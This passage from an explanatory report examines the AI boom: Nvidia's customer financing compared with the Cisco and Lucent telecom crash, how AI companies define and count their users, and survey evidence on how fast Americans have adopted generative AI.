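Huang has called the charge of circularity "ridiculous" (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record*). Nvidia argued in a November 2025 memo to analysts that it didn't rely on vendor financing to grow and that the companies it invested in earned most of their revenue from outside customers. The first argument was stronger then than it is now, because most of the $42.4 billion of share purchases came later. The second is still credible, since OpenAI and Anthropic have large sales to businesses and consumers.

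Such deals also have an ordinary business reason. A developer without enough computing capacity to serve its customers may be unable to pay for a data centre in advance, and a bank may not know how to judge the risk. A supplier that understands the market can help the developer expand sooner and take a share of the gains. Nvidia describes land, electricity and buildings as critical to the expansion, and its guarantees are meant to help customers obtain them.

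Huang also argues that demand no longer depends on a single developer. When Nvidia (2026) reported its results in August, he said that "one lab alone was driving the buildout" a year earlier, but that many now were. A wider range of buyers makes Nvidia less vulnerable to the failure of any one of them, but it offers less protection if many of those buyers share the same investors, or if all the buyers depend on the same forecast of AI sales.

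In the spring of 2026, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, reportedly questioned how the company chose which borrowers to support and how it valued its guarantees (Estrada, 2026, *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia's SEC probe puts CFO Colette*). In November she told investors that Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective" in its support, and that the OpenAI guarantee takes effect only once the project's financing, land, power and computing orders are under way. This condition protects Nvidia from guaranteeing a project that never starts, but Nvidia is still exposed if the project opens and attracts too few customers.

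Dina (2026), in *‘I don’t even need you guys’*, noted a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huang had already begun to pull back from such financing by then. If sales to AI clouds held up with less help from Nvidia, the case that outside demand supports those sales would be much stronger.

Investors grew more worried about the risk in July 2026, but they still thought Nvidia very likely to pay its debts. After news of deals potentially worth more than $750 billion, the price of insuring Nvidia's debt for five years reached a record 0.82% a year, or $82,000 for every $10 million. If lenders expected to recover 40% of their money after a default, that price would imply a default risk of about 1.4% a year.

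The fall of more than 20% in Nvidia's share price in the week to November 20 is harder to interpret, because the SEC was investigating the company's accounting and Huang had also resigned over a personal scandal. The board didn't reinstate him until November 23. The inquiry was at an early stage, and The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026) noted that it could end without charges. The focus of the inquiry is not public, so the inquiry isn't evidence that the financing deals broke any rule.

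### Cisco, Lucent and the traffic myth

Telecom companies made a comparable bet in the late 1990s, when they laid fibre-optic cable and bought equipment for the internet traffic they expected. Sales at Cisco, which sold the routers and switches that direct this traffic, grew from $4.1 billion in its 1996 financial year to $18.9 billion in 2000, an average of 47% a year. In March 2000, Cisco was briefly the most valuable company in the world.

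Then Cisco's customers cut their orders, and its sales fell 30%, from $6.7 billion in the quarter to January 2001 to $4.7 billion in the next. It wrote off about $2.2 billion of excess inventory, because it had promised to buy components in advance to avoid shortages. Some customers had ordered more than they needed, placing orders for the same equipment with several suppliers to be sure of getting it. Nvidia's supply commitments carry the same kind of risk, though its agreements may be easier to adjust.

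Lucent, a telephone equipment maker that was once part of AT&T, lent heavily to its customers. By late 2000 it had committed about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, roughly a quarter of its yearly revenue. In 1998 it had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young company that offered businesses wireless internet connections. Winstar would spend the money mostly on Lucent's equipment and services. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend more. Lucent lost $16 billion that financial year because of falling sales, restructuring costs and bad loans. It merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006.

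Nvidia's guarantees, which could reach $118 billion, are larger relative to revenue than Lucent's lending was. They equal about a third of Nvidia's $362 billion revenue in the twelve months to October 2026. But they equal only about half a year of its net income, whereas Lucent had committed more than six times its profit for 2000. Nvidia could therefore absorb losses like those that crippled Lucent, though its profit would suffer for a year.

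The telecom companies based their forecasts partly on the false claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing 12.5-fold a year. Executives and analysts repeated the claim, and it appeared in a US government report. It came largely from WorldCom, a telecom company whose subsidiary UUNet ran one of the biggest internet networks.

In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), Andrew Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman of AT&T Labs tested the claim. They estimated traffic from the capacity of the main networks, evidence of how heavily carriers used that capacity, and records some networks published. They found that traffic had grown at roughly the claimed rate for a short time in 1995 and 1996, but had otherwise about doubled each year. Odlyzko's later estimates showed that it kept doubling yearly into the early 2000s.

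Over four years, traffic that doubles annually grows 16-fold, while traffic that doubles every hundred days grows about 25,000-fold. A carrier that believed the faster rate could build far too much capacity even though demand for the internet was growing quickly. Better equipment added to the glut because it let each fibre carry many times more data. By common estimates, less than 5% of installed fibre was in use by 2002.

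### How far the comparison holds

Odlyzko could check the traffic claims because some networks published records. Outsiders have less evidence of how fully AI chips are used, and most of it comes from sellers. Nvidia (2025) quoted Huang as saying that "cloud GPUs are sold out". Anthropic's willingness to pay extra for short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026 is better evidence, because it cost the company money. Together, these two pieces of evidence suggest that AI data centres are much busier than the fibre networks of 2001 were. But Cisco's customers also faced shortages in 2000, less than a year before the glut, so a shortage is weak evidence of what demand will be once the capacity on order arrives.

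Many telecom carriers had small revenues and large debts, so they stopped ordering equipment when lenders withdrew. By contrast, more than half of Nvidia's data centre sales go to the largest cloud and internet companies, most of which have big profits from other businesses. Those companies could survive if their AI investments failed, though they could still cut their orders quickly. The smaller AI cloud companies look more like the telecom carriers, and their share of Nvidia's sales is rising.

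Chips also age much faster than cable. Fibre laid in 1999 could carry traffic for decades, so it remained largely useful while demand caught up. An AI chip may be worth operating for about five years, and newer models can make it uncompetitive sooner. Nvidia's latest system, Vera Rubin, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Suppliers therefore get steadier replacement orders, as in the accelerator example, but the chips' owners lose most of a data centre's value if it sits idle for three years.

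The telecom crash did little to slow the growth of internet use, and cheap surplus capacity helped later companies offer video and other services that needed fast connections. The investors who had paid for that capacity often got little of the benefit. Global Crossing, which had built an undersea cable network and listed assets of about $22 billion, went bankrupt in 2002, and a Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of the reorganised business for $250 million. WorldCom went bankrupt the same year after a huge accounting fraud, and its shareholders lost everything.

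Cisco survived, and its sales roughly tripled between 2000 and 2025. But its shares fell almost 90% by October 2002 and didn't regain their 2000 peak until December 2025.

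## User counts published by AI companies

The user counts that AI companies publish are the most widely quoted evidence of AI use. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026). No rules define a user the way accounting rules define revenue, so each company can choose its own definition and change it later.

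### ChatGPT's users since 2022

| Date | Users, millions | Definition | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 5, 2022 | 1 | Sign-ups in the first five days | Sam Altman, OpenAI |
| January 2023 | 100 | Monthly users | Estimate by the bank UBS |
| November 2023 | 100 | Weekly users | OpenAI |
| August 2024 | 200 | Weekly users | OpenAI |
| December 2024 | 300 | Weekly users | OpenAI |
| Early 2025 | 500 | Weekly users | OpenAI |
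| August 2025 | 700 | Weekly users | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | 800 | Weekly users | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | 900 | Weekly users | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | 1,000 | Monthly users of the mobile app | Estimate by Sensor Tower |
| July 31, 2026 | 1,000 | Active users of all OpenAI products | OpenAI |
| September 29, 2026 | 1,200 | Weekly users | OpenAI |
| December 2, 2026 | 1,200 | Weekly users | OpenAI |

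Other outlets repeated most of OpenAI's statements. Google's *AI has transformed the tech industry* gives the 200 million and 500 million figures, Outlook Business' *ChatGPT Prompts Climbs to 2.5 Billion Daily Prompts* gives the 300 million, and Newsio (2025) gives the 700 million. Mr Branding's *OpenAI Reports 900M Weekly ChatGPT Users, 50M Subscribers, 9M Paying Business Users* (2026) gives the February 2026 count. The September 2026 count comes from *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ.

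UBS analysts, not OpenAI, produced the estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million users in January 2023. They based it on web-traffic data from the research company Similarweb, which put ChatGPT's daily visitors that month at about 13 million. Web traffic would be a poor guide today, because 83% of AI use takes place in mobile apps, according to Graphite's *Five Percent*. Sensor Tower's estimate, which TechSpot reported in *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), covers the app but not the website.

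When OpenAI announced in July that it had a billion active users, it used a different definition from before. The figure covered all its products, including the coding tool Codex, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and OpenAI didn't say in the announcement over what period those users were active. Hess reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (2026) that internal data showed ChatGPT alone had close to a billion weekly users by then. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

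Weekly users rose 3.5-fold between August 2024 and August 2025, but only 1.5-fold between October 2025 and September 2026. However, ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with an OpenAI product manager, reports a gain of 200 million over two months in the late summer of 2026. Rounding may account for part of that gain, because "more than one billion" could mean 1.01 billion or 1.19 billion.

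About 6 billion people use the internet, and roughly 1.1 billion of them live in China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. If each weekly user is a different person, ChatGPT reaches about a quarter of internet users outside China each week.

User growth explains little of OpenAI's revenue growth in 2026. Between late February and mid-August, its revenue run rate rose about 60%, while its number of users rose about 11%. Most of the increase must have come from higher revenue per user, including revenue from businesses.

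### What makes someone an active user

OpenAI counts people as active in its research releases if they sent a message in the seven days before the start of a month. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses this rule and excludes users under 18, so its figures may differ from the company's headline user count.

The choice of week can also affect the figures. Under this rule, the January figure covers the last week of December, when many offices and schools are closed. The September figure covers the end of August, and the October figure covers a week when most students are back in class, so a rise from September to October may be partly seasonal.

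The length of the period matters much more. Suppose a search engine also offers a chatbot, and its log for 28 days shows four groups of people. The activity of the second and third groups is spread evenly over the days.

| Group | People | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Regulars | 100 | Send the chatbot a message every day |
| Occasional users | 210 | Send one message a week |
| Triers | 560 | Send one message in the whole 28 days |
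| Searchers | 3,000 | Never open the chatbot, but see an AI summary above their search results |

The chatbot has 150 users on any one day: all 100 regulars, 30 occasional users (210 ÷ 7) and 20 triers (560 ÷ 28). Over a week, it has 450, made up of 100 regulars, 210 occasional users and 140 triers. Over the 28 days, it has 870, or 3,870 if the company also counts everyone who saw a summary. The company could truthfully announce any of these figures, though the largest is about 26 times the smallest.

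Companies also count accounts more easily than people. If 90 of the regulars use a second account for work, the weekly total rises from 450 to 540. People who use a chatbot without signing in, as ChatGPT has allowed since 2024, are even harder to count because the company can recognise only a browser or a device. It would count one person with a phone and a laptop as two users, and a family sharing a tablet as one.

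Automated traffic adds accounts that belong to no individual. A shop might set up 50 accounts and have a program message the AI from each one every hour to write product descriptions. Unless the AI company detects the program, all 50 accounts look like regular users.

Two figures for ChatGPT from the spring of 2025 show how loosely people use these numbers. Google cited both the 500 million weekly users and a remark by Altman that "10% of the world" used ChatGPT, which would be about 800 million people. The second figure may cover a longer period or be a rough guess. Google was defending itself in an antitrust case at the time and had a reason to stress its rival's size.

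### Gemini, Meta AI, Copilot and Doubao

Most of ChatGPT's competitors publish monthly user counts, and several of them run inside products that already had a billion or more users. The figures in the table come from the companies themselves, except the one for Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which is an estimate by the Chinese research company QuestMobile. The figures' dates are too far apart to rank the chatbots by number of users.

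| Product | Monthly users, millions | Date | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini app | 750 | February 2026 | The chatbot itself |
| Google's AI Overviews | 2,000 | July 2025 | AI summaries in search results |
| Meta AI | 1,000 | May 2025 | An assistant in WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and its own app |
| Microsoft's Copilot apps | 150 | October 2025 | Assistants for consumers and workers |
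| All Microsoft AI features | 900 | October 2025 | Any Microsoft product with an AI feature |
| Doubao | 172 | September 2025 | The chatbot itself |

Microsoft's two counts differ sixfold because someone can use an AI feature in a familiar program without opening a Copilot app. Google's figures differ in the same way. Newsio reported that in July 2025 Google had 450 million monthly users for the Gemini app and about 2 billion for AI Overviews. A person who searches for a train timetable and gets an AI summary above the links hasn't decided to use AI, and may not read the summary.

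The number of people who see Google's AI summaries depends mainly on how many already use the search engine and how often Google displays a summary. Google could add hundreds of millions of AI users in a day by showing summaries for more searches. Use of a chatbot that people must open deliberately is better evidence that they want it. Built-in features can still be useful, and some people probably rely heavily on AI summaries.

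Outside estimates suggest that Gemini's chatbot was gaining market share in its own right. ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, according to Apptopia data in Fortune (2026). ChatGPT's weekly users roughly doubled over the same period, so its share fell because rivals grew faster, not necessarily because users left.

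### The race to 100 million

Charts of how long products took to reach 100 million users usually list ChatGPT at two months, based on a UBS estimate of monthly users. ChatGPT took about a year to reach 100 million weekly users, a stricter measure that OpenAI reports.

Start dates also affect the figures for older products. Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004 and didn't admit the general public until September 2006. It reached 100 million users in August 2008, four and a half years after it opened, and for more than half of that time most people could not join. BNN Bloomberg says Facebook took six years to reach a billion users, while The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* says eight and a half. Facebook passed a billion monthly users in September 2012, so the shorter figure probably starts from the public opening. ChatGPT was faster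 by either count, at about three years and eight months.

Earlier products also had fewer people to reach. Facebook had signed up about 7% of the roughly 1.5 billion people online when it passed 100 million users. In January 2023, more than 5 billion people were online, so 100 million users made up less than 2% of them.

AI Frontier's *Adopted faster than any technology in history* compares the five days ChatGPT took to reach a million users with two years for Twitter and three and a half for Netflix. Netflix began by mailing rented DVDs to Americans who owned a DVD player and were willing to pay. The telephone needed a wire to every home, and a caller gained little from it until other people had one too. ChatGPT, by contrast, was a free website that worked on devices people already owned, and a user could get as much from it however few others used it.

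These advantages allow a product to spread in weeks, but they don't explain why ChatGPT did. Every free website launched in 2022 could reach the same billions of people, and almost none gained a large audience. ChatGPT's early growth is therefore good evidence that it attracted unusual interest compared with other websites of its time, but much weaker evidence that AI will matter more than the telephone.

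Threads beat ChatGPT's user-growth record because Meta let people join with their existing Instagram log-in. Daily use of Threads then fell by more than 80% within weeks, but the number of accounts did not fall, since it was a running total of sign-ups.

Threads then recovered more slowly than it had launched. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2023 that it had just under 100 million monthly users. The count passed 200 million in August 2024 and 350 million in April 2025. Meta had added features missing at launch, such as a website, and promoted Threads posts inside Instagram and Facebook. The first week would have led someone to expect too much of the following months, and the first month too little of the following years.

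Weekly user counts are better than sign-ups, but they don't show how many people left. ChatGPT gained roughly 100 million weekly users between February and July 2026. The gain would be the same whether 100 million people joined and nobody left or 300 million joined and 200 million left.

### What usage logs add

A company's logs can show how much people use a product and what they use it for. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, published in September 2025, presented the largest such study at the time. Software sorted a sample of more than a million conversations by topic and purpose, so the researchers didn't have to read private messages. The sample covered the Free, Plus and Pro plans from May 2024 to June 2025.

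By July 2025, about 700 million weekly ChatGPT users were sending 18 billion messages a week, according to a study summarized in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is about 26 messages per user per week, up from 23 in December 2024, when 300 million weekly users were sending about a billion messages a day. Total messages rose about 2.6-fold in those seven months, almost entirely because ChatGPT gained users, while messages per user rose only about 10%.

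Work and personal messages to ChatGPT were roughly equal in number in June 2024, but by July 2025 about 73% were personal, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Personal messages increased about eightfold over that period, and the shares imply that work messages roughly tripled. The most common subjects were practical guidance (28.3% of messages), writing (28.1%) and seeking information (21.3%).

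OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular data series called Signals. In its October 2026 release, work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests, as Rijo reported in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026). Signals and the 2025 study evidently measure work differently. Combining them would show work's share rising from 27% in mid-2025 to 32% in September 2026, although it fell within each series.

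Some of the decline may also reflect people moving their work elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the series excludes business accounts and Codex, so it probably understates business and technical use. If a programmer switches from pasting code into ChatGPT to using Codex, the series no longer counts that work, even if they now use AI all day.

Signals data also offer some evidence that people's use deepens over time. In its June 2026 analysis, OpenAI found that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than they had at first and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The sample covered accounts created from mid-October 2025 onwards, and the data ended on May 31, 2026, so only people who joined in the first six or seven weeks could be tracked for six months.

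The analysis leaves out anyone who sent no messages in the first 28 days, and it's unclear whether its average includes people who stopped later. Suppose 100 people each send 10 messages in their first month. Six months later, 40 have quit and the other 60 send 15 each. Use per remaining user is up 50%, but total messages have fallen from 1,000 to 900. A 50% rise is strong evidence that people keep using ChatGPT if the average counts the quitters as zeros, but it is compatible with heavy losses if the average excludes them.

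Researchers outside OpenAI have to use logs that people choose to share, and the results depend on who shares them. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) studied 37,845 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of transcripts from people who agreed to be recorded in exchange for free chatbot access. Work made up 61.1% of the Australian conversations, compared with 37.3% in the Signals data. However, the study counted academic activity as work, and WildChat's users may be unusual. Self-expression, which includes small talk and role play, rose from under 10% of the Australian conversations for most of 2024 to 60% in June 2025. Such a large change suggests that the mix of contributors had changed.

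*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) analyzed 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and reached a different result. Most use was personal in all four countries, and schoolwork was about as common as paid work. This supports OpenAI's finding that most consumer use is personal, though people who donate their chats may not be typical either.

### How many users pay

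Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. Kowalski pointed out in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans* (2026) that OpenAI's latest count of paying subscribers includes business plans, whereas its February count of 50 million covered only consumers. Mr Branding gives 9 million paying business users for February, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Date | Plans | Paying, millions | Weekly users, millions | Paying share |
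|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Consumer | 35 | 700 | 5.0% |
| February 2026 | Consumer | 50 | 900 | 5.6% |
| February 2026 | Consumer and business | 59 | 900 | 6.6% |
| December 2026 | Consumer and business | 100 | 1,200 | 8.3% |

On the broader definition, paying users rose by about 70% in nine months instead of doubling. They still grew about twice as fast as weekly users, reversing the pattern of 2024 and early 2025, when paying users grew more slowly than the total. Faisal notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how the 100 million divides between individuals and businesses, or whether it includes education accounts.

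Paying subscribers also bring OpenAI very different amounts of revenue. When the company launched its cheap Go plan in the United States in January 2026, the plan cost $8 a month, while the most expensive individual plan cost $200. Advertising to free users has brought in very little so far. It had reached an annual run rate of $2 billion before the holidays, which is less than $2 a year for each weekly ChatGPT user who didn't pay. A Go subscriber paying the American launch price brings in about 50 times as much.

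## Population surveys: generative AI, the computer and the internet

Surveys can estimate what share of a population uses AI, which company user counts don't show. Researchers can also compare AI with the computer and the internet, because the US Census Bureau asked Americans about both as they spread. In the best-known comparison, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) found that AI had spread faster than either earlier technology. They later revised their figures, and the size of the difference depends on which date is used as the start for each technology.

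### How the economists measured adoption

Bick and colleagues added questions about AI to an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 that has run since 2020. They collected 5,014 responses in August 2024 and 5,329 in November. After dropping unusable responses, they had 9,742 people, 6,951 of whom had jobs.

The survey company Qualtrics recruited the respondents from a panel of about 15 million people. The panel isn't a random sample of Americans, so Qualtrics sent invitations to match the population by age, education, income and other traits. Bick and colleagues then weighted the answers to match the Current Population Survey (CPS), the Census Bureau survey behind the official unemployment rate. Weighting can correct for having too few young people, but not for any tendency of panel members to be more at ease with technology than other people of the same age and education.

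To make the comparison fair, Bick and colleagues copied the wording of old CPS questions. In October 1984, CPS interviewers asked workers whether they directly used a computer for their job. In 2024, the economists asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and asked a similar question about use outside work. Before these questions, they defined generative AI, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and asked whether people had heard of it. The 25.5% who said no skipped the rest and counted as non-users.

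The CPS asked about computers six times between 1984 and 2003, but not about the internet until 2001. For the internet's early years, Bick and colleagues used estimates from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that works largely from subscriber records. The two internet series agree closely where they overlap, but the ITU series covers people of all ages. The ITU estimated that about 20% of Americans used the internet in 1997. If children and people over 64 were half as likely to be online as everyone else, the rate among those aged 18 to 64 was about 25%.

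Finally, to align the technologies, Bick and colleagues measured adoption of each from what they considered its first mass-market product, choosing the dates partly by asking ChatGPT. They started computers at the release of the IBM PC in August 1981, the internet at April 1995, when the US government retired its own network and opened the internet to commercial traffic, and generative AI at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

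### Home, work and daily use in late 2024

The table gives the original estimates. The figures for work are shares of employed people, and the others are shares of all adults aged 18 to 64.

| Place of use | Use generative AI | Used it every day in the previous week |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 39.6% | 9.2% |
| At work | 26.5% | 9.0% (every workday) |
| Outside work | 33.7% | 5.2% |

Two years after ChatGPT's release, generative AI's adoption rate was about twice that of the internet after two years or the computer after three. Nearly all of AI's lead over the computer came from use outside work, where 34% of adults used AI, compared with 5% who used a computer at home in 1984. At work, the rates were close, at 26.5% for AI and 25% for the computer.

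Cost probably explains much of this pattern. The basic IBM PC sold for $1,565 in 1981, more than $5,000 in today's money, without a monitor or disk drive, while ChatGPT was free. Employers paid for office computers in 1984, so workers paid little for either technology, and adoption rates at work were similar. In Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*, Deming called the computer and the internet "base layers" that made AI easy to adopt.

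Similar kinds of workers took up the computer and generative AI early, but the gap between men and women reversed. People with a degree were about twice as likely as others to use either technology at work. In 1984, 30% of working women used a computer, compared with 24% of men, because many women worked as secretaries and administrators. In 2024, 22% of working women used generative AI, compared with 29% of men.

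Bick and colleagues checked their results by asking a different online panel the same questions in December 2024, and 40.7% of that panel used AI. They also compared their figures with those of the Pew Research Center, which draws its sample from postal addresses and includes people without internet access. Pew found in February 2024 that 27% of adults under 65 had ever used ChatGPT, and Bick and colleagues found 29% some months later. These results make it less likely that an unusually tech-minded panel inflated the estimates. But the two online panels answered the same questionnaire, so the agreement between them doesn't rule out a fault in the questions.

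### From nearly 40% to 45%

In 2025 Bick, Blandin and Deming raised their estimates for late 2024. The table compares the abstract of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) in the June draft, the October revision and the journal version, which *Management Science* published online in January 2026.

| Version | Adults who use AI | Workers who used it in the previous week | Workers who used it every workday | Adoption at work compared with the PC |
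|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | nearly 40% | 23% | 9% | as fast |
| October 2025 | 45% | 27% | 10% | as fast |
| January 2026 | 45% | 27% | 10% | faster |

A note added to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), a post by the same economists, attributes the revision to a change in the order of the survey questions. The opening question, which screened out people who said they hadn't heard of generative AI, may be the source of the problem, since someone can use ChatGPT every week without knowing the term. The revised average for the two 2024 waves is about six points higher than the original. The opening question alone could explain that difference if just under a quarter of the people it screened out were users. Question order can also affect answers in other ways, for example by reminding people of products they had forgotten.

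The October draft already had the higher estimates but still used the more cautious "as fast", which was later changed to "faster". The stronger wording fits the revised data better. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* now gives 33.3% for August 2024 and 31.0% for November. The average of 32% after two years is clearly above the 25% for the computer after three years, whereas the original 26.5% was not.

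Adult use has been growing by about ten percentage points a year, so the revision equals roughly seven months of growth. Comparing the original 40% with the latest 62% overstates the increase since 2024 by about five points.

### Moving the starting dates

The choice of starting date can change a technology's adoption record far more than the revision did. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that three popular home computers, the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80, went on sale in 1977, and that counting from that year would make computer adoption look slower. They started with the IBM PC instead because it was the first computer to sell more than a million units.

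About 40% of Americans used the internet five years after 1995, and about 40% used computers 12 years after the IBM PC, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). Readers can use those dates to recalculate how long each technology took to reach 40% from a different starting point. The times for AI are upper limits, because 45% of adults already used it when the surveys began.

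| Starting point | Generative AI | Internet | Personal computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The economists' choice | ChatGPT, 2022: under 2 years | Commercial traffic, 1995: 5 years | IBM PC, 1981: 12 years |
| Early products for enthusiasts | GPT-3, 2020: 4 years | Dial-up access, 1989: 11 years | Apple II and rivals, 1977: 16 years |
| Underlying invention | Transformer, 2017: 7 years | ARPANET, 1969: 31 years | Microprocessor, 1971: 22 years |

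GPT-3 was the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT, and the transformer is the design behind almost all current language models. ARPANET was the research network that the internet grew out of.

AI comes first in every row. The internet and the computer swap places in the last row, so their ranking is less certain than AI's. AI loses its lead only with an early starting date for AI and a late one for the internet. AI took seven years from the transformer, compared with five for the internet from 1995. The two tie if the internet is measured from 1993, when the Mosaic browser made the web easy to use. Measured from GPT-3, AI took about a year less than the internet's shortest time, a small lead given that the internet figure covers all ages.

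There are reasons to reject the earliest starting dates for AI. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 mainly to programmers who applied for access, so the public had little to adopt. Epoch AI adds that Google was using transformers in its search engine, which had billions of users, before ChatGPT existed. Anyone who dates AI from the transformer should therefore count those searchers as AI users, which would make AI's early adoption enormous. A starting date has to match the technology whose users are being counted. The same reasoning counts against dating the internet from April 1995, because the ITU estimates that about 9% of Americans were already online that year.

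The result for work was less robust. *Computing Inequality* (Autor, Katz and Krueger, 1998) used the same Census Bureau surveys and found that the share of workers using a computer rose from 25% in 1984 to 37% in 1989 and 47% in 1993. If the share rose steadily between surveys, it was about 28% a little over four years after the IBM PC's release. The same time had passed since GPT-3's release in late 2024, when the original estimate of 26.5% would have put AI slightly behind the computer. The revised estimate of 32% puts AI slightly ahead.

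Later data have removed most of that doubt. By the second quarter of 2026, 45% of workers used AI, three and a half years after ChatGPT was released and just under six years after GPT-3. Computers took nearly 12 years from the release of the IBM PC to reach a similar level.

### Adoption since 2024

The table gives the revised quarterly series. The figures for all adults come from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*.

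| Quarter | Adults who use AI for any purpose | Workers who use AI for their job |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% |
| Q4 2024 | 46.3% | 31.0% |
| Q1 2025 | 48.0% | 32.7% |
| Q2 2025 | 51.9% | 35.1% |
| Q3 2025 | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| Q4 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% |
| Q1 2026 | 57.9% | 43.4% |
| Q2 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% |

Generative AI use outside work also rose, from 45.9% of adults in the second quarter of 2025 to 54.8% a year later, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*.

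Overall adoption of generative AI grew by 9.9 percentage points in both the first year of the series and the latest year, so it shows no sign of levelling off. The share of adults using AI rose from 45% to 62% in 21 months, while the internet took between two and three years to cover a similar range after 2000. AI gained most of its lead over the internet before the first survey, by reaching 45% in less than two years. Since then, its adoption has been only moderately faster.

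Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a web page that tracks AI surveys, reports 62% adoption in May 2026. The figure comes from the same survey, so it isn't independent confirmation. The page also reports that nearly 90% of users use AI every week but only about a quarter use it every day. That works out to daily use by roughly 15% of adults.

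### Why surveys disagree about work

Stanford's page also shows three surveys of AI use at work. Two, by Bick and colleagues and by the polling company Gallup, find that use is still growing, while the third, by the economist Jonathan Hartley and colleagues, finds a fall. *The Economist* reported in November 2025 that Hartley's estimate had dropped from 46% of workers in June to 37% in September.

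Surveys report different levels of AI use partly because they define it differently. Gallup asks about AI of any kind and counts people who use it only a few times a year. It found that 50% of employees used AI in February 2026, up from 21% in mid-2023, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). Bick and colleagues, who ask only about generative AI, found 43% for the same quarter. The two surveys differ much less on daily use. Gallup found that 13% of employees used AI daily in February, and Bick and colleagues had found 12% of workers did in November. Estimates varied more in earlier years. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a review of 16 surveys of people and businesses from about mid-2024, whose estimates of AI use for work ranged from 5% to 40%.

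Different definitions can't explain why one survey's figures fall while the others' rise, unless people's understanding of the question changes. Stanford's page suggests that people tend to report tools they recognise as generative AI, and may leave out AI features inside familiar programs. As software companies build AI into email and spreadsheets, some workers could therefore use it more and report it less. Pressure at work may also affect people's answers. Allen thinks that some people hid their AI use when companies were worried about security, and that managers may now exaggerate it because their companies expect results.

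Chance also affects the shorter-term changes. With about 3,500 workers in each wave, an estimate near 40% has a margin of error of at least 1.6 points in either direction. The fall in work use between the two 2024 waves could therefore be mostly noise, but the ten-point rise between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 is too large for that. Hartley's nine-point drop within three months, in a survey of several thousand people, is also too large to be due to chance alone. A change in who answered is a more likely cause than millions of workers giving up AI over one summer, especially as no other large survey recorded such a drop. Overall, the evidence suggests that work use continued to grow through mid-2026.

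The trend in daily use is harder to read because it rests on smaller groups. Allen reports that daily use at work rose by about a third in the year to November 2025, from 9.1% of workers to 12%. But the estimate was already 10.6% in the first wave, in August 2024, and that figure predates the revision that raised the other estimates. Daily use therefore grew by at most about an eighth over the fifteen months to November 2025.

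### The 53% in Stanford's AI Index

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* states that generative AI reached 53% "population-level adoption" within three years. The figure is for American adults aged 18 to 64. The report's chart credits Harvard's Project on Workforce, which publishes Bick and colleagues' survey results. It pools the survey's waves by year, and the four waves of 2025 average 52.6%.

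The 53% and 28.3% in the report's list of highlights both describe Americans in 2025. This is easy to miss because the highlight follows the 53% with adoption rates for different countries, including 28.3% for the United States, which ranks 24th worldwide. A reader could conclude that Americans lag far behind a world average of 53%. SmarterX, a company that covers AI for businesses, described the 53% as "global population adoption".

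The lower number comes from Microsoft, which estimates AI use from anonymous records of device activity and adjusts for people the records miss. The two measures differ by nearly half. Occasional users can't account for the gap, since almost 90% of the users in Bick and colleagues' survey use AI weekly. Some respondents may say they use AI when they rarely do. Microsoft's records cover mostly desktop computers, so it has to estimate AI use on phones, where most of it happens. Its figures are probably better for comparing countries than for judging how many Americans use AI.

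### American households since 1900

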